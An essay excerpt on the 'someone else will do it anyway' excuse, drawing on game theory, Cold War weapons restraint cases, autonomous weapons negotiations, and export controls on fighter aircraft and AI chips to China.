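Suppose two people fish the same lake, and each person's hourly catch is 12 kilos minus one kilo for every hour the two fish in total.

| | Your hours | Rival's hours | Your catch | Rival's catch |
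|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4 | 4 | 16 kg | 16 kg |
| Kantian equilibrium | 3 | 3 | 18 kg | 18 kg |
| You keep to 3 hours, rival does what pays best | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 kg | 20.25 kg |

"If I don't catch them, someone else will" is half true on this lake. If you cut your fishing from four hours to three, a rival trying to maximize their own catch adds half an hour. Yet you would both catch more if you both kept to three hours, and neither of you needs to care about the other to see this. Roemer stresses this because he thinks people confuse cooperation with altruism.

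The bottom row shows the weakness of this approach. A rival who doesn't reason the same way gains at your expense, and does better than either of you would in equilibrium. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantian players have an advantage over Nash players as long as they can tell which kind of player they are facing. If they can't, natural selection favours the Nash players.

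The rule also works best among people in the same position. If positions differ, people may disagree about which action they most want everyone to take. For example, an AI company three months ahead of its rival would probably want both companies to pause for a different length of time than the rival would. Grillo (2026) proposes a version of universal reasoning that guarantees everyone a better outcome than the Nash equilibrium, and says that other versions do not guarantee this.

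### Being ready to stop if others would

The philosopher Felix Pinkert (2015) asks less of people who know that their rivals won't cooperate. In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, he imagines that Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each factory employs 100 people, and the waste from either one would kill the fish that another 100 people live on. If only one owner cleans up, that owner can't compete, and that factory's workers lose their jobs. If both clean up, 300 people keep their livelihoods, compared with 200 if both pollute and 100 if only one does. Each owner would pollute no matter what the other did, and both know this.

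Ann or Ben would only make matters worse by cleaning up alone, so Pinkert concludes that neither acts wrongly by polluting. Their fault, in his view, is that each would go on polluting even if the other stopped. A good agent, he argues, does what is best given how others behave and is also ready to do what would be best if they behaved differently. If Ann were ready to clean up as soon as Ben did, only Ben would be at fault.

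The excuse "someone else will do it anyway" can be sound and still leave a person open to criticism if they would carry on after everyone else had stopped. When Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, he was describing the readiness that Pinkert requires. Pinkert adds, more tentatively, that people should make their readiness known. For example, he suggests that a dealer who supplies a warlord with weapons sign a contract not to sell if enough other dealers sign too. The dealer could also show readiness by not selling, though Pinkert admits that this can be costly and achieve nothing if the other dealers aren't interested.

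Readiness is useful only if people can see what others do or talk beforehand. If Ann and Ben have to choose at the same time without talking, neither can respond to the other. Ann should then clean up if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ben will. If they can talk first, they only need to convince each other that they will clean up, because neither would gain by breaking the agreement, unlike players in a prisoner's dilemma.

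*The Difference We Make* (Forcehimes and Semrau 2015) objects that acting well now can conflict with being ready to act well later. Killing one child may be the only way to stop a murderer from killing twenty, but it could harden the person who does it and make them act worse in the future. This is a problem for Pinkert's theory in general, but it is hardly a problem for a company that only has to be willing to stop if its rivals do.

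Forcehimes and Semrau's other objection, which is more relevant to rivals who blame each other, is that Pinkert never explains how Ann and Ben became so stubborn. Becoming stubborn does no harm if the other person already is, but Ann and Ben can't both have had that excuse from the start. Either one of them did something wrong earlier, which ordinary consequentialists can already condemn, or there was a good reason for the stubbornness. So when two companies each say they must continue because the other will, it is worth finding out how each became committed.

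### "What if everyone did that?"

This familiar reply to the excuse is usually false as a prediction. One chemist's decision to accept or refuse a job doesn't make eleven others do the same. Acting as though everyone would follow can also do harm. Pinkert calls it reckless, because Ann would have to clean up while Ben kept polluting, and her cleanup would put 100 people out of work without saving any fish.

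It works much better as a test of fairness, that is, of whether you are allowing yourself something you couldn't accept everyone in your position doing. The rival who fishes for four and a half hours catches 20.25 kilos only because you stop after three. If you both fished that long, you would catch 13.5 kilos each. The rival is taking advantage of your restraint, and you can fairly complain even though nobody expects others to copy the rival's greed.

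The complaint is weaker when nobody else is holding back. If Ben is going to pollute anyway, he shows no restraint for Ann to exploit by polluting too. The eight chemists are in an odder position because, if they all accept on the grounds that the others will, the excuse is true for each of them only because the other seven are using it. All eight would have preferred the six posts to stay empty.

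## Weapons that states built, gave up or delayed

When governments justify building a weapon by saying that a rival will build it anyway, they usually have to guess what the rival is doing. Archives and memoirs have since shown what many of those rivals were doing, so we can check some of the guesses and ask what restraint changed or might have changed.

### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

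Britain and the United States began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, had qualms about joining. In his 1985 memoir, he wrote that he overcame them by convincing himself that only an Allied bomb, and the threat of retaliation, could stop Germany from using its own (reproduced in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

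The fear was reasonable. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, points out in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that physicists in several countries were pursuing the same research, and that four governments decided during the war whether to pursue a bomb. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union went ahead, on very different scales, while Germany in effect chose not to. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources he would need, Heisenberg asked for so little money that Speer concluded the physicists weren't serious. Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg was reluctant, mistaken or both.

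The Allies didn't know for more than two years that Germany had given up on building a bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Rotblat had been unhappy at Los Alamos since March, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. When he learned that they had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for England on Christmas Eve.

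Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives the reasons he heard for staying from colleagues who had also joined because of Germany. Most often they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on the belief that had started the project, that a rival would build the bomb.

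Rotblat's departure didn't slow the work, and it had almost no effect on his colleagues at the time because he wasn't allowed to explain it. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He refuted it easily, but the intelligence chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. For years, hardly anyone heard about Rotblat's resignation, unlike Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic.

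If the whole project had stopped, the Soviet Union was the country most likely to build the bomb instead. It had excellent physicists, who had estimated a bomb's critical mass before Germany invaded. One of them grew more determined when American journals stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly inferred that there was a secret project and wrote to Stalin in 1942, according to The New York Review of Books. But the Soviet effort was still small in May 1945, when its leaders asked for about 400 more people for their main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it the country's top priority. By 1951 it employed over 600,000 people, most of them mining uranium or building plants.

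The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed an American design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without espionage, though more slowly. He doubts that Stalin would have given up on building one if the Americans had been more open with him. So the Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb anyway, but the American bomb made the work urgent and provided a design to follow.

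### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test ended the American monopoly and started a secret argument in Washington about whether to respond by building a hydrogen bomb. This weapon, then called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and its designers expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October, and none of the eight members present supported a crash programme. They gave such a programme a better than even chance of success within five years. But they believed that a bomb with no upper limit to its power could be used only to kill civilians on a vast scale.

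Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They hoped to set an example, but their case didn't depend on anyone following it. They were not certain that the Soviet Union would succeed in building a Super within ten years. They thought an American Super would not deter it from trying, and that if it succeeded, the existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

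The committee still recommended making more material for atomic bombs, developing smaller ones for the battlefield, and testing "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient. The members thought the United States would give up very little by abstaining (C in the formula), even if replacement were certain.

Supporters of the Super thought C was enormous. They argued that the Soviet Union would eventually build a hydrogen bomb, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best. President Truman agreed with them on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to the State Department official Gordon Arneson, Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice.

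Truman's question was a poor test of whether to go ahead. Even if the Russians could build the bomb, they might not have built it as quickly if the Americans abstained, and an American bomb might not have been much use if the Russians built one. The same day, he announced that he had told the commission to continue its work on all atomic weapons, "including the so-called hydrogen or super-bomb" (History Today, *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*).

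### What the Soviet Union was doing

Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb for years. German Goncharov, who worked on the Soviet weapons, reconstructed the programme's history from official documents in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996). He writes that reports of American research arrived from 1945 and that a small team began theoretical work in 1946. In March 1948 Fuchs handed over a detailed account of American ideas. Soviet leaders took this as evidence that the Americans might be making great progress, and in June they ordered their own scientists to investigate every promising design. The new team included Andrei Sakharov, who within months thought of a different kind of bomb, the Layer Cake, which alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

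At that stage, each government was responding to what it thought the other might do. The American project that alarmed Moscow in 1948 had low priority and had produced nothing usable.

In June 1949 Soviet scientists drew up a research plan for the hydrogen bomb and recommended how to organise the work. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the nuclear programme, made no new administrative decisions about it until the day Truman announced that the United States would continue work on its own hydrogen bomb. Within four days, Beria's committee was discussing how to speed up the work, Goncharov writes in *The Race Accelerates*. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton bomb. In his covering letter to Stalin, described by Holloway, Beria conceded that the weapon would be difficult and expensive to build but argued that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy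 was going to have one.

Truman's announcement probably led Beria to act sooner on a plan he would have taken up at some point anyway. He had been preoccupied with the first atomic test, and in December 1949 the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory had already ordered more theorists to join the hydrogen bomb group.

In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway doubts that Stalin would have matched American restraint, because of his "malevolent and suspicious personality" (as quoted in a notice by Amok Dispatch). Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in both cases. Sakharov had no part in Stalin's decisions and was writing decades later, but by then he was the Soviet government's most famous critic and had little reason to defend the arms race. His view and Holloway's make a negotiated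 renunciation in 1950 look very unlikely.

### If Truman had said no

American restraint could still have delayed the hydrogen bomb, even if the Soviet Union had not matched it. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the American programme and later ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to estimate the delay. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), which he expanded into his book *The Advisors*, York assumed that the United States followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union ignored the American example.

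The United States exploded a ten-megaton device called Mike in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested the Layer Cake, with a yield of about 400 kilotons, in August 1953 and its first multi-stage superbomb in November 1955. York supposed that without Truman's order the Layer Cake test would still have happened when it did, and would have frightened the Americans into a crash programme. He thought that, with better computers and several more years of theory, they would have tested a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

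| | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the world would have gone almost three more years without a superbomb, and the two countries would have got theirs at about the same time. Meanwhile, the United States would have had the 500-kiloton atomic bomb it tested in 1952, which was more powerful than the Layer Cake. It also had far more weapons, with 3,057 bombs in 1955 to the Soviet Union's 200, according to Wellerstein (2012) in *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?*

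York thought the delay might also have left the decision to Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the chance of an agreement between them at much less than even, but thought one would have been valuable enough to justify a small risk.

York expected the Soviet superbomb to take longer in his most probable world because the Soviets would have had no Mike test to learn from. He was roughly right that an American test helped them, but it was Bravo, in March 1954, rather than Mike. According to Holloway, the Soviet government wasn't even sure that Mike had been a fusion explosion. Beria did demand greater efforts a month after Mike, but on the Layer Cake. Soviet scientists had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952 without much success. Bravo's 15 megatons convinced them that the Americans had found a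 much better design, and by the end of April 1954 they had worked out how to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel.

In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that fallout from the American tests could have revealed the design. Holloway says Soviet scientists never did the necessary analysis. He cites their November 1955 letter to Khrushchev, in which they could only guess from the size of the explosions that the Americans had had the same idea. Knowing that a superbomb was possible seems to have been enough for them to work out the design. The American success helped the Soviet program, so an American pause could have delayed both countries.

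York's reconstruction is probably weakest on American politics. He assumes that the United States would have held off from January 1950 to August 1953. Yet Fuchs confessed in the same week as Truman's announcement, and the Korean War began that June. Truman would have had to defend renouncing the hydrogen bomb with a spy in the news who had given the Soviets American research on it. If he had changed his mind by the summer, the delay would have been six months instead of three years. Wellerstein also raises a technical doubt. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the American design in 1951 while working on the crash programme, and nobody knows when they would have found it otherwise.

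York's main conclusion still holds. It depended on the United States being far enough ahead in other weapons to respond in time, not on Stalin being trustworthy. The Soviet Union probably wouldn't have held back, as supporters of the Super argued, but they were wrong to conclude that American restraint would have been a disaster.

### The missile gap

Supporters of the Super, the proposed American hydrogen bomb, overestimated the danger of the Soviet programme. A few years later, Americans worried about hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist.

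In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The next month a panel advising Eisenhower warned that the United States could soon be vulnerable to a missile attack. In 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of deploying its first. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

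Khrushchev was bluffing. The first Soviet missile was huge, slow to fuel and too expensive to deploy in large numbers. In September 1961, after a year of satellite photographs, American intelligence lowered its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was around half a dozen, and the United States was well ahead.

Eisenhower had suspected this, partly because spy planes had found so few missile sites. He expanded the American missile programme but resisted the much larger build-up his critics wanted, and this did not make the country less safe. His restraint hurt him politically, since he couldn't explain it without revealing the spy flights.

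Kennedy's government learned in its first year that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The programme outlasted the belief that had justified it, as the Manhattan Project had. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under both Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal.

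After the Soviet Union backed down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, its leaders decided to match the American numbers. Holloway thinks they did this more because they believed the United States wouldn't otherwise treat them as equals than to destroy particular targets. By the mid-1980s they had an estimated 40,000 nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011) quotes a preface to the book *The Advisors* in which York complains that American policy made the arms race faster than "was really necessary for America's own national security". The missile gap is better evidence for this than the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet Union was hardly racing during the supposed gap.

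### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He didn't make this conditional on what the Soviet Union did. American officials assumed the Soviets had their own programme but knew little about it.

Nixon's advisers had told him that germs were slow and unpredictable on the battlefield. Germs are also cheap, and the biologist Matthew Meselson had argued that the United States would be foolish to pioneer a weapon that could make poor countries as dangerous as rich ones. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anybody used germs against it. Nixon was therefore giving up weapons he had no plan to use, hoping that others would find them less tempting.

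At first, restraint seemed to spread. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States, Britain and many other countries. The treaty bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but has no inspections.

The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, defected in 1989 and 1992 and described a system employing tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

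The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale. Whether that made Nixon's decision a mistake depends on what an American programme would have achieved. It couldn't have protected anybody from Soviet anthrax, and the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons for retaliation. The Soviet programme was also decades older than Nixon's announcement, so keeping the American one wouldn't have removed the Soviet Union's reason for having its own. C was therefore close to zero, and a rival can't easily exploit an unconditional renunciation when C is zero.

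American restraint could have made things worse if it had tempted the Soviet Union to expand its own programme. Some Soviet officials may have seen a chance to get ahead, and some biologists saw a way to get money for modern genetics. But Alibek wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon and thought the Americans had only hidden their work better. If most of them thought so, they were responding to a programme that no longer existed. Nixon had ended it without giving the Soviet Union a good way to confirm that he had.

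That is a reason to regret the lack of inspections more than the renunciation, although inspectors would have had a hard job, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Outside the Soviet Union, the treaty may have done more good. More than 180 countries have joined, and only a few are known to have broken it, among them Iraq and South Africa. No one knows how many would have developed biological weapons if the two strongest powers had openly kept theirs.

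### Nuclear tests and blinding lasers

Nuclear states matched each other's restraint over testing, then abandoned it, then matched it again. The Soviet Union said in March 1958 that it would stop testing, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain carried out their planned tests and stopped at the end of October. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, none of the three tested a nuclear bomb for almost three years. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

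Each side suspected that the other might cheat underground, where small explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. But the Soviet Union broke the moratorium openly, announcing on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and exploding a bomb two days later. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at 50 megatons. The Soviet Union had clearly been preparing for some time, whereas the United States needed until the following April to begin a full series of atmospheric tests.

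Holloway recounts that Sakharov had campaigned against nuclear testing and clashed with Khrushchev over it, yet helped design the 50-megaton bomb. Sakharov thought it his duty to give his country a deterrent while arguing that it should stop testing. His position was close to what Pinkert calls readiness.

The moratorium's collapse gave the Soviet Union a head start of some months, which didn't change the military balance. In June 1963 Kennedy tried again, promising not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. The treaty worked because it banned less than the moratorium had. The countries could go on improving their weapons underground, and aircraft and monitoring stations could detect explosions in the atmosphere. The treaty greatly reduced fallout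 but did little to slow the arms race.

The ban on blinding lasers is a simpler success. In the mid-1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising a laser that it said could do so from kilometres away. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban. The Pentagon opposed it at first, but in September 1995 renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The next month, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol banning them. The US Army cancelled its weapon at about the same time.

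The protocol still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily or guide bombs, so armies gave up very little. They also had their own soldiers' eyesight to protect. The protocol provides for no inspections, yet blinding lasers haven't become a normal weapon of war.

### Comparing the decisions

The table includes whether a weapon is still useful when the rival has it too, because a state has less to lose by not building a weapon that is useful only while the rival lacks it.

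| Decision | Was the rival's programme independent? | Useful without a monopoly? | Could rivals check? | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, from late 1944 | Germany's was, but had stalled; the Soviet one drew on American secrets | Yes, as a deterrent | No | No bomb to use against Japan; no head start on the Soviet Union |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Partly; American news and tests sped it up | Only a little more than large atomic bombs | Tests, but not research | Probably small for a few years |
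| Long-range missiles, 1957–61 | Yes, but tiny | Yes | Hardly, before satellites | High if nobody built any; low for a smaller build-up |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Hardly, for a nuclear power | No | Very small |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Yes | Yes, for improving weapons | In the atmosphere, but not always underground | Some months of preparation |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Yes | Hardly | Barely | Very small |

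Whether a state's weapons programme is independent of its rivals' is a poor guide to whether restraint will last. China had its own laser and gave it up, while the Soviets followed the American hydrogen bomb programme closely but would probably have continued their own anyway. Verification is also a poor guide. The laser ban has held without it, and the test moratorium collapsed even though other countries could detect the explosions.

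How much a state would lose by abstaining explains the record better. States gave up blinding lasers and biological weapons when they had little use for them, and kept testing nuclear weapons underground because they still wanted better warheads. This supports the deflating view that governments renounce the weapons they didn't much want. But verification matters more when a weapon is valuable, as the missile gap showed. Satellites couldn't make either side disarm, but they revealed that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, which removed one bad reason for the United States to build more.

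Six decisions are too few to establish any of this, and they aren't a fair sample. Historians write about weapons that somebody built or publicly renounced. If a government quietly drops an idea because its rival has shown no interest, there may be no crisis, no treaty and hardly any documents. Leaving out such cases makes racing look harder to avoid than it is. The sample also leaves out successful cheating, so restraint looks safer than it is. The Soviet germ programme might still be unknown if scientists hadn't defected and the government hadn't fallen. It isn't clear which omission is larger.

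To estimate dates for what would have happened otherwise, York had to change one decision and keep most of the rest of history as it was. His estimates become less trustworthy the further they are from January 1950. Counterfactuals are most reliable over short periods and where documents show somebody waiting for a particular event, as Beria seems to have been. They are much less reliable for judging whether Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have banned a bomb that neither of them had.

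Hindsight can also be unfair to the people who decided. Truman couldn't read Beria's papers, and the scientists who feared a German bomb in 1941 were right to take the possibility seriously. It is fairer to judge them by whether they kept checking that their rival was still building the weapon. Rotblat did, and he left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort. The governments in these cases seldom planned for what to do if the rival turned out not to be building one.

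### Autonomous weapons in November 2026

For 13 years, governments have used the convention that contains the laser ban, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. According to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October 2026. The Peruvian diplomat Elmer Schialer had proposed that the convention's members negotiate a draft treaty by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted one in 2027.

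The conference in Geneva the next month produced less. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to draw up rules, and governments will decide later whether to make them binding. The United States had wanted to spend five years on a non-binding agreement.

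Autonomous weapons resemble missiles more than blinding lasers. Several countries are developing them independently, and an army has plenty of use for them even if its enemy has them too. They are also harder to count than missiles, because whether a drone needs a person's approval to attack depends on its software, which a satellite photograph can't show.

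## Refusing to sell: arms exports and AI chips

When a government considers blocking an arms sale, somebody nearly always says that the buyer will get the weapons from France, Russia or China instead. Chip companies similarly say that their customers will turn to Huawei. These sellers can name the rival product, which Truman's advisers could not do for the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The United States has a formal procedure for testing whether the rival could deliver.

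### Foreign availability

American companies need a licence to export many goods with military uses. If the government refuses a licence on national security grounds, the exporter can argue that the refusal is pointless because the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* lists four things the evidence must establish.

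| Criterion | What it means | Evidence the bureau accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Contracts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | Lists of components and where they come from |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the American control ineffective | Production rates, inventories, spare factory capacity |
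| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, technology, performance, maintainability and service life | Samples, side-by-side tests, users' statements |

A catalogue or a newspaper article is rarely enough, because the bureau usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion. For China, Russia and 23 other "controlled countries", the quantity available must meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would add little to its strength.

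The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide an exporter's claim. If the claim succeeds, the secretary removes the licence requirement or approves the sale, unless there is a separate foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can override the finding for six months, and for up to twelve more if talks are going well, but the government must use that time to negotiate with the countries that supply the substitute. If they won't stop supplying it, the control ends. The president therefore has at most 18 months to lower p, the chance of replacement in the formula.

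The rules also guard against selling in instalments. An exporter who successfully challenges a single refused licence can sell only the quantity in the application, and the secretary won't approve even that if the sale would itself make the control ineffective. Otherwise each exporter could argue that its own shipment was too small to matter.

In 2015 the Commerce Department used the procedure to drop a licence requirement for plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon. SEMI, an American trade association, had argued that the requirement no longer kept these machines from China, and the department found that a Chinese company, AMEC, was making comparable ones in sufficient quantity. The finding didn't show that China could make everything else a chip factory needs, and since 2022 the United States has restricted equipment for advanced Chinese factories by other means.

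Exporters seldom use the procedure. In an undated notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only two claims, at 255 hours of paperwork each. The procedure also applies only to controls imposed for national security. The licensing policy for AI chips falls under "regional stability", so Nvidia can't use the four criteria to get that policy lifted. The rules on chips for supercomputers include a weaker version. If an unrestricted foreign product performs the same function, officials consider the application case by case, but they don't have to approve it.

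Still, the four criteria would improve most arguments about replacement. They put the burden of proof on the person who wants to sell. They also look at what the buyer can get now, so a prediction that some rival will catch up in five years wouldn't count. Their main defect is that they are all or nothing. A substitute that does 60% of the job fails the test, although the American refusal then prevents only the other 40%.

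### Fighter aircraft

Saudi Arabia's purchase of Tornados from Britain is a strong example for arms dealers who argue that if they don't sell, someone else will. In 1985 the Saudis wanted more American F-15 fighters, but opposition in Congress kept the Reagan administration from selling them. That September the Saudis agreed to buy 72 Tornados instead. The first arrived the following March, because Britain could divert aircraft that were already in production. British companies had also been training Saudi pilots and maintaining Saudi aircraft since the 1960s.

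Pakistan had a much harder time. In October 1990 the United States cut off military aid and sales because President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Pakistan never received 28 F-16s it had paid for, which went into storage in the Arizona desert. It bought second-hand Mirages from Australia and cheaper, less capable fighters from China. It then developed a new fighter, the JF-17, with China. The first JF-17s, which had Russian engines, reached Pakistan in 2007. By then the United States had agreed to sell it F-16s again.

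So China did step in, but for 17 years Pakistan had fewer and worse aircraft than it had ordered. H′ was well below H for most of that time, even though p was close to 1. The refusal failed at its main purpose, since Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but it probably did reduce the harm Pakistan's air force could do.

South Africa relied more on its own factories after the United Nations banned arms sales to it in 1977. It became good at making artillery and armoured vehicles, and it rebuilt its old Mirage fighters with Israeli help. But it retired its maritime patrol aircraft in 1984 without a proper replacement, and by the late 1980s its fighters were struggling against the newer Soviet ones that Cuban pilots flew in Angola.

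An air force can't easily switch suppliers. Missiles and radars have to work with the aircraft that carry them. Pilots and mechanics need retraining, and the new supplier's parts won't fit the old fleet. An air force that buys from a second country usually has to run two sets of workshops for decades.

This makes a refusal to supply spare parts far more powerful than a refusal to sell something new. Iran had received 79 American F-14s before its 1979 revolution, and no other country made them. Afterwards it got weapons from China and North Korea, but it had to strip some of its F-14s for parts, make other parts itself and buy more on the black market to keep the rest flying. In 2007, the Pentagon was shredding its own retired F-14s to keep the parts from reaching Iran.

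The Trump administration's claim in 2019 that someone else would arm Saudi Arabia had the same problem. Russia or China could have offered the Saudis new aircraft, but neither could have maintained the F-15s they already had. Rifle ammunition is easier to replace, because factories in dozens of countries make the same calibres and soldiers need no retraining to use it.

A supplier can sometimes block its own replacement, too. In 1978 the United States stopped Sweden from selling Viggen fighters to India because the engine was based on an American design. India bought the Anglo-French Jaguar instead. The source of a replacement's components therefore matters in a foreign availability claim.

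The systematic evidence is thin. Michael Brzoska's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (2008) examined 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005. They were more successful at changing what the target imported than at changing its policies, and they worked better when many countries took part. Jennifer Erickson's *Stopping the Legal Flow of Weapons* (2013) found that governments generally did export less to countries under embargo. Both results suggest that embargoes have some effect. But Erickson studied only whether exporters restrain themselves. To estimate how much of a refusal's effect remains after the buyer turns to other sellers, somebody would have to follow each blocked order and find out what the buyer got instead, when it arrived and how well it worked. I expect the answer would differ enormously between fighter jets and ammunition, so a single average might not be much use.

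### Nvidia's market share

Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train AI, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, DW reported. He said Chinese researchers would use "the second-best" if they couldn't get Nvidia's chips, and that the controls had given local companies "the spirit" to compete, according to a summary by OODA Loop.

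Huang claims that Chinese buyers already have a substitute, and that refusing to sell makes the substitute better, so the reactions to abstaining (R) do harm instead of good. These claims don't depend on each other, so the second could be true even if the first is false.

His evidence is that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50% in four years. By October 2025 he was saying it had fallen to zero (Fortune, 2025). But market share is a bad measure of replacement. Suppose Chinese companies buy 95 chips from Nvidia and 5 from Huawei. Nvidia then stops selling, and Huawei increases its output to 20. Nvidia's share falls from 95% to zero and Huawei's rises from 5% to 100%, but the buyers now get 20 chips instead of 100. Huawei has replaced only 15 of Nvidia's 95 chips, so about 84% of them (80 ÷ 95) have not been replaced. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators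 to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast with the same problem, because 90% of a market that is short of chips may not be many chips.

Beijing also caused part of the fall. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the weaker chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell. A government that expects to be cut off may prefer to build up its own suppliers early, whatever the foreign seller decides.

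### How many chips Huawei can make

It would be easy to show that Huawei's chips are available in China. Huawei's biggest problem is making enough of them. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that all the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

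Those figures are forecasts from 2025, and Huawei has since sped up. At its annual conference in September 2026, it said the training version of its Ascend 960 chip would arrive three quarters early (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, which limits how much the earlier launch helps customers.

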